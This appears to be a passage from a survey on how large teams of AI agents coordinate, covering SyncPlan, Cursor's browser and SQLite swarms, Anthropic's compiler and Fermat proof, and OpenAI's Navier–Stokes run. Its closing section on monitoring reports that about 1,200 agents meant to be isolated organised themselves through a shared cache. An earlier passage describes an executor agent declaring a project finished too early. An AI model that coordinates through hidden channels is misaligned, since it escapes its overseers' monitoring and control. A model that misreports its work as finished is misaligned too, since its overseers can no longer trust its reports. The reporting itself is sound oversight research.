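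The lists can include steps that make an agent wait until a teammate reaches a certain point in that teammate's list, or until something in the surroundings changes, such as a pot finishing cooking. The other agents carry on while it waits. This turns an instruction like "serve the soup after your partner has brought a plate" into a condition that a program can check.

Wait steps can cause a deadlock, in which agent A waits for agent B while B waits for A. At every frame of the game, a program therefore records which agent each waiting agent is waiting for. If these links form a cycle, the coordinator makes a new plan. A small neural network also compares the remaining plan with the current state of the game and triggers a new plan if it classifies the old one as outdated.

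You et al. tested two cooks in several kitchens. In the disturbed versions, a cook might drop an item or be moved to a different place, or a pot might spill some of its contents. The last column is for policies that learned the game by practising in a population of agents, without a language model or a plan.

| Kitchen | SyncPlan | Best other language-model system | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
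| Coordination, undisturbed | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| Coordination, disturbed | 93% | 72% | 89% |
| Ring, disturbed | 88% | 76% | 96% |
| Symmetric, disturbed | 100% | 96% | 98% |

In the undisturbed kitchen, SyncPlan took 4.9 seconds, while the other language-model systems took between 13 minutes and 5.5 hours because they called the model repeatedly. The learned policies took 0.23 seconds and did better than SyncPlan in the ring-shaped kitchen. A joint plan made during play is therefore not clearly worth the extra time in a fixed game that agents can practise beforehand.

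The timing of replanning mattered. In a separate set of tests in the disturbed coordination kitchen, the full system succeeded 94% of the time. It succeeded 82% of the time without the network that detects outdated plans, and only 24% of the time when it replanned at short fixed intervals instead. Frequent replanning interrupted actions already under way. In the undisturbed kitchen, the network made no difference because the first plan never went out of date.

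You et al. also tested SyncPlan on *Honor of Kings*, a battle game between two teams of five, in which the coordinator directed up to five heroes to defeat a chosen enemy. SyncPlan succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the best rival. Most of this lead came from training the coordinator on the game. With the same untrained model as that rival, SyncPlan succeeded 74% of the time. Even then, it ran in less than half the rival's time, so planning further ahead saved time without special training.

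Nobody has tested SyncPlan and DeLM on the same tasks. SyncPlan suits agents that must act at the right moment and whose possible actions are known in advance. DeLM suits work in which agents discover what needs doing as they go and can use each other's unfinished results. A supervisor can see from SyncPlan's lists what every agent is supposed to do before it acts, while DeLM's record contains only the findings that agents choose to publish.

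SyncPlan's deadlock check looks for agents waiting on one another in a circle, so it would not have detected the stall in Tambe's helicopter company after its scout crashed. The company was waiting for the scout, but the scout was not waiting for anyone. SyncPlan's network for detecting outdated plans might have detected the crash if its training had included similar cases. You et al. list recovery from lasting stalls as future work.

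## Reports from large working teams of AI agents

Most of the language-model teams described so far had fewer than ten agents and worked for minutes or hours. Companies have put hundreds or thousands of agents on one project for days, and have published accounts of how they organised them. These accounts cover real work, but they rarely include a control group, such as a second team that does the same job with the same models but is organised differently. The people who built the system usually wrote the account, and they work for companies that sell models or coding tools. Such reports are good evidence that an arrangement can work, or that it can fail in a particular way, but weaker evidence about why.

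### Twenty equals and one shared file

Cursor wanted its agents to build a web browser from scratch. The engineer Wilson Lin first had an agent plan the browser's major parts and their dependencies, then started agents on those parts by hand. This was faster than using one agent, but the results were little better, because the agents couldn't communicate or report problems with the project as a whole.

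Lin then tried the opposite approach and described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026. Agents of equal status chose their own work by reading a shared file that listed what each agent was doing. To claim a task, an agent locked the file, added its entry and released the lock. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

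A looser rule then replaced the lock, and a change failed only if another agent had edited the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult tasks. They were in a similar position to the robots that kept collecting boxes instead of going to the crate. A small fix is useful whatever the others do, while a large change may be wasted if the others keep editing the same code.

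### Planners who appoint planners

Cursor's next team had a planner that wrote out the whole approach, an executor that gave tasks to workers, and a judge that decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the problems, but Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes it as too rigid. The whole team had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents that had gone wrong often couldn't correct course until the next round. Lin then let the executor plan as it went along. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early, apparently because it had too many duties.

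In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers each do one task in their own copy of the code and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note on what it did, what it found and any remaining concerns. The plan therefore keeps changing during the work, like the partial plans of Grosz and Kraus's cooks.

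Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Lin also said that most changes did not conflict because the planners gave out tasks that rarely overlapped.

Lin left some things uncoordinated on purpose. Lin removed an agent that checked and merged everybody's changes because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be free of errors was worse. One typing mistake could halt the whole team, because many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Lin dropped the rule and accepted a small, steady number of errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards.

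The browser itself is harder to judge. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, tried to build the program and searched back through 100 saved versions without finding one that compiled cleanly. Cursor then added instructions, and Willison got a working browser window by following them. In Lin's demonstration, the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and without JavaScript. Cursor's tolerance of errors may explain some of the failed builds, but Cursor did not mention that tolerance in its first announcement.

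Later that month, Willison (2026) described a basic browser renderer that one engineer had built with one agent in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. It may do less than Cursor's browser, but it shows why the missing control group matters, since readers can't tell from the million lines alone how much the other agents contributed.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A team without planners at Anthropic did much better. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

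The agents had no orchestrator and no way to send messages. Each repeated the same cycle:

1. It chose a task, usually the next obvious problem, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose something else.
2. It did the work in its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim.
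3. A new session started with no memory of the last one, and used the notes and progress files in the repository to work out what to do next.

This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons. Once nearly all of them passed, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

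Carlini got them moving again by changing the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. It now compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler that was known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could hand some of the files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Like the identical robots in the corridor, they had needed something to make them act differently, and the random selection provided it. (Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler handled both, and Carlini needed another technique to find those.)

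The compiler relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on some processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are turned off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but attempts to remove the remaining limitations still frequently broke something.

### Why one team of equals failed and the other succeeded

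The two teams were about the same size, so the number of agents can't explain the difference. They did differ in several other ways:

| | Cursor's team of equals | Anthropic's compiler team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 16 |
| Models | Probably GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claiming a task | One file and one lock for everybody | A separate file for each task |
| Finding a task | Judging what a browser needed next | Mostly choosing a failing test |

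The locks probably caused much of the waiting. At Cursor, an agent that forgot to release the lock held up all the others, while a forgotten claim in the compiler project would block only one task. But this doesn't explain why Cursor's agents kept choosing easy work after Lin removed the locks.

The models matter too. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile large real programs. Lin found that models differed in how well they followed instructions and stayed focused over long periods, and that the wording of the instructions mattered even more. Yet the compiler team got stuck and recovered without any change of model, and apparently without any change in the number of agents or the method of claiming tasks.

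That episode is the closest either project comes to a controlled comparison, and it favours separable tasks as the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents likewise gained most on financial analysis, whose parts are nearly separate. The tests made the compiler work separable, so their quality is not really a rival explanation. Browser work can also be divided, but Cursor's equal-status agents had to find the divisions themselves.

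Carlini also gave some agents on the compiler team special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster and writing documentation. The tests show whether a feature works, but they don't detect when two agents have written the same code.

### The environment in place of a planner

A planner has to divide the work, keep agents from duplicating it and check the results. In the compiler project, failing tests served to divide the work, claim files prevented duplication, and the tests were also used to check the results. Carlini also divided the testing among the agents. In the quick version of the test suite, each agent ran its own fixed random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, so together they covered far more than any one agent did.

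The tests and harness therefore replaced much of the need for a planner, but only because a person had planned them. Carlini reports spending most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When the existing way of dividing the work failed at the Linux kernel, Carlini noticed and created a new way to divide it. The project is good evidence that agents can coordinate without a joint plan while they work, but not that they can do so without someone planning for the whole team beforehand and replanning when it gets stuck.

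In a later project at Anthropic, the agents divided the work themselves. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using the language Lean. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. In 11 days, the agents proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

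DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, also credits the graph and says that without it the agents had duplicated work. But Prove2Me's designers come from Columbia, and one of them now works at Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation. People also occasionally told the agents which theorems to prioritize, but they wrote none of the mathematics beyond the statement to be proved.

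This arrangement suits mathematics unusually well because an agent can use a statement without knowing how another agent will prove it, and Lean checks that the proof fits the statement exactly. CooperBench's programmers had no such guarantee when they agreed which lines to edit but not what values their code should use. A statement can still be false, and so impossible to prove, so other agents usually checked it before anyone worked on it. They caught several false statements early.

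The graph also made progress visible to all the agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that three agents noted the proof of one major theorem within 25 seconds of each other, a few minutes after the platform marked it as proved. None of them had to wait for a message from whoever had finished it.

### Planners with a better environment

Newer teams combine planners with a carefully designed environment. In Martin (2026), *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. One agent led and 999 helped. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

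Agents may still need a prepared division of work. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 proved results from the first attempt. The team also had a newer model and many more agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the lead.

Cursor's later work comes closer to a controlled test. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new version of Cursor's system on the same task, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet or the original code. Cursor then scored their work on a large set of database queries that the agents had not seen.

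Both versions had planners and workers, but the old one still had serious trouble with what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners who don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways. Adding planners had partly moved the coordination problem from the workers to the planners.

In the new version, planners must make sure that each question is decided in only one part of the project. They record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to that document. A neutral agent resolves conflicting edits. An agent may also deliberately change central code and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the original then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters the failure finds the comment and adapts its own part. Lin compares another feature, a guide that the agents write for their successors, to the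 stigmergy of ants and termites.

After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the difference in coordination was enormous:

| With Grok 4.5 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours (Cursor stopped it) | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
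| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old version saved changes at about 70 times the rate of the new one, but Lin suspects that most of this activity was wasted effort. With another combination of models, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

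The results show that two teams with planners can perform very differently, depending on how the planners share decisions and how the environment handles collisions between agents. Cursor changed many things at once, so the results don't show which change helped most. Nobody ran a team of equals in the improved environment to test how much the planners added.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

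The largest team in these reports, with about 10,000 agents working at once, studied the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the team's proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

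OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run.

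The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that eventually found the proof. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the researcher Dan Roberts told Metz that the staff's role was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

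People therefore planned the division between groups and controlled what passed from one to another. In this kind of search, separating the groups makes a mistaken idea less likely to spread to everyone, while occasional exchanges let good ideas reach other groups. However, OpenAI did not test this arrangement against one large group.

The published account leaves out how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether any of them led the others, whether they had a shared task list, and who received which messages. It also omits the number of groups and how far a smaller group would have got. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. They probably did most of their work alone between messages, but this average is consistent with both a strict hierarchy and a loosely organized group. The case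 is therefore little help in deciding whether such a team needs a joint plan.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The article also quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computation cost several million dollars.

### What the operators could see

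A large team produces far more activity than a person can review. Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a timestamp, then used its own software to search the logs for recurring problems. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, a program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

Monitoring works best when operators know which channels the agents are using. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another organised themselves through a shared cache over several days in July 2026. So unplanned coordination can escape operators' notice.
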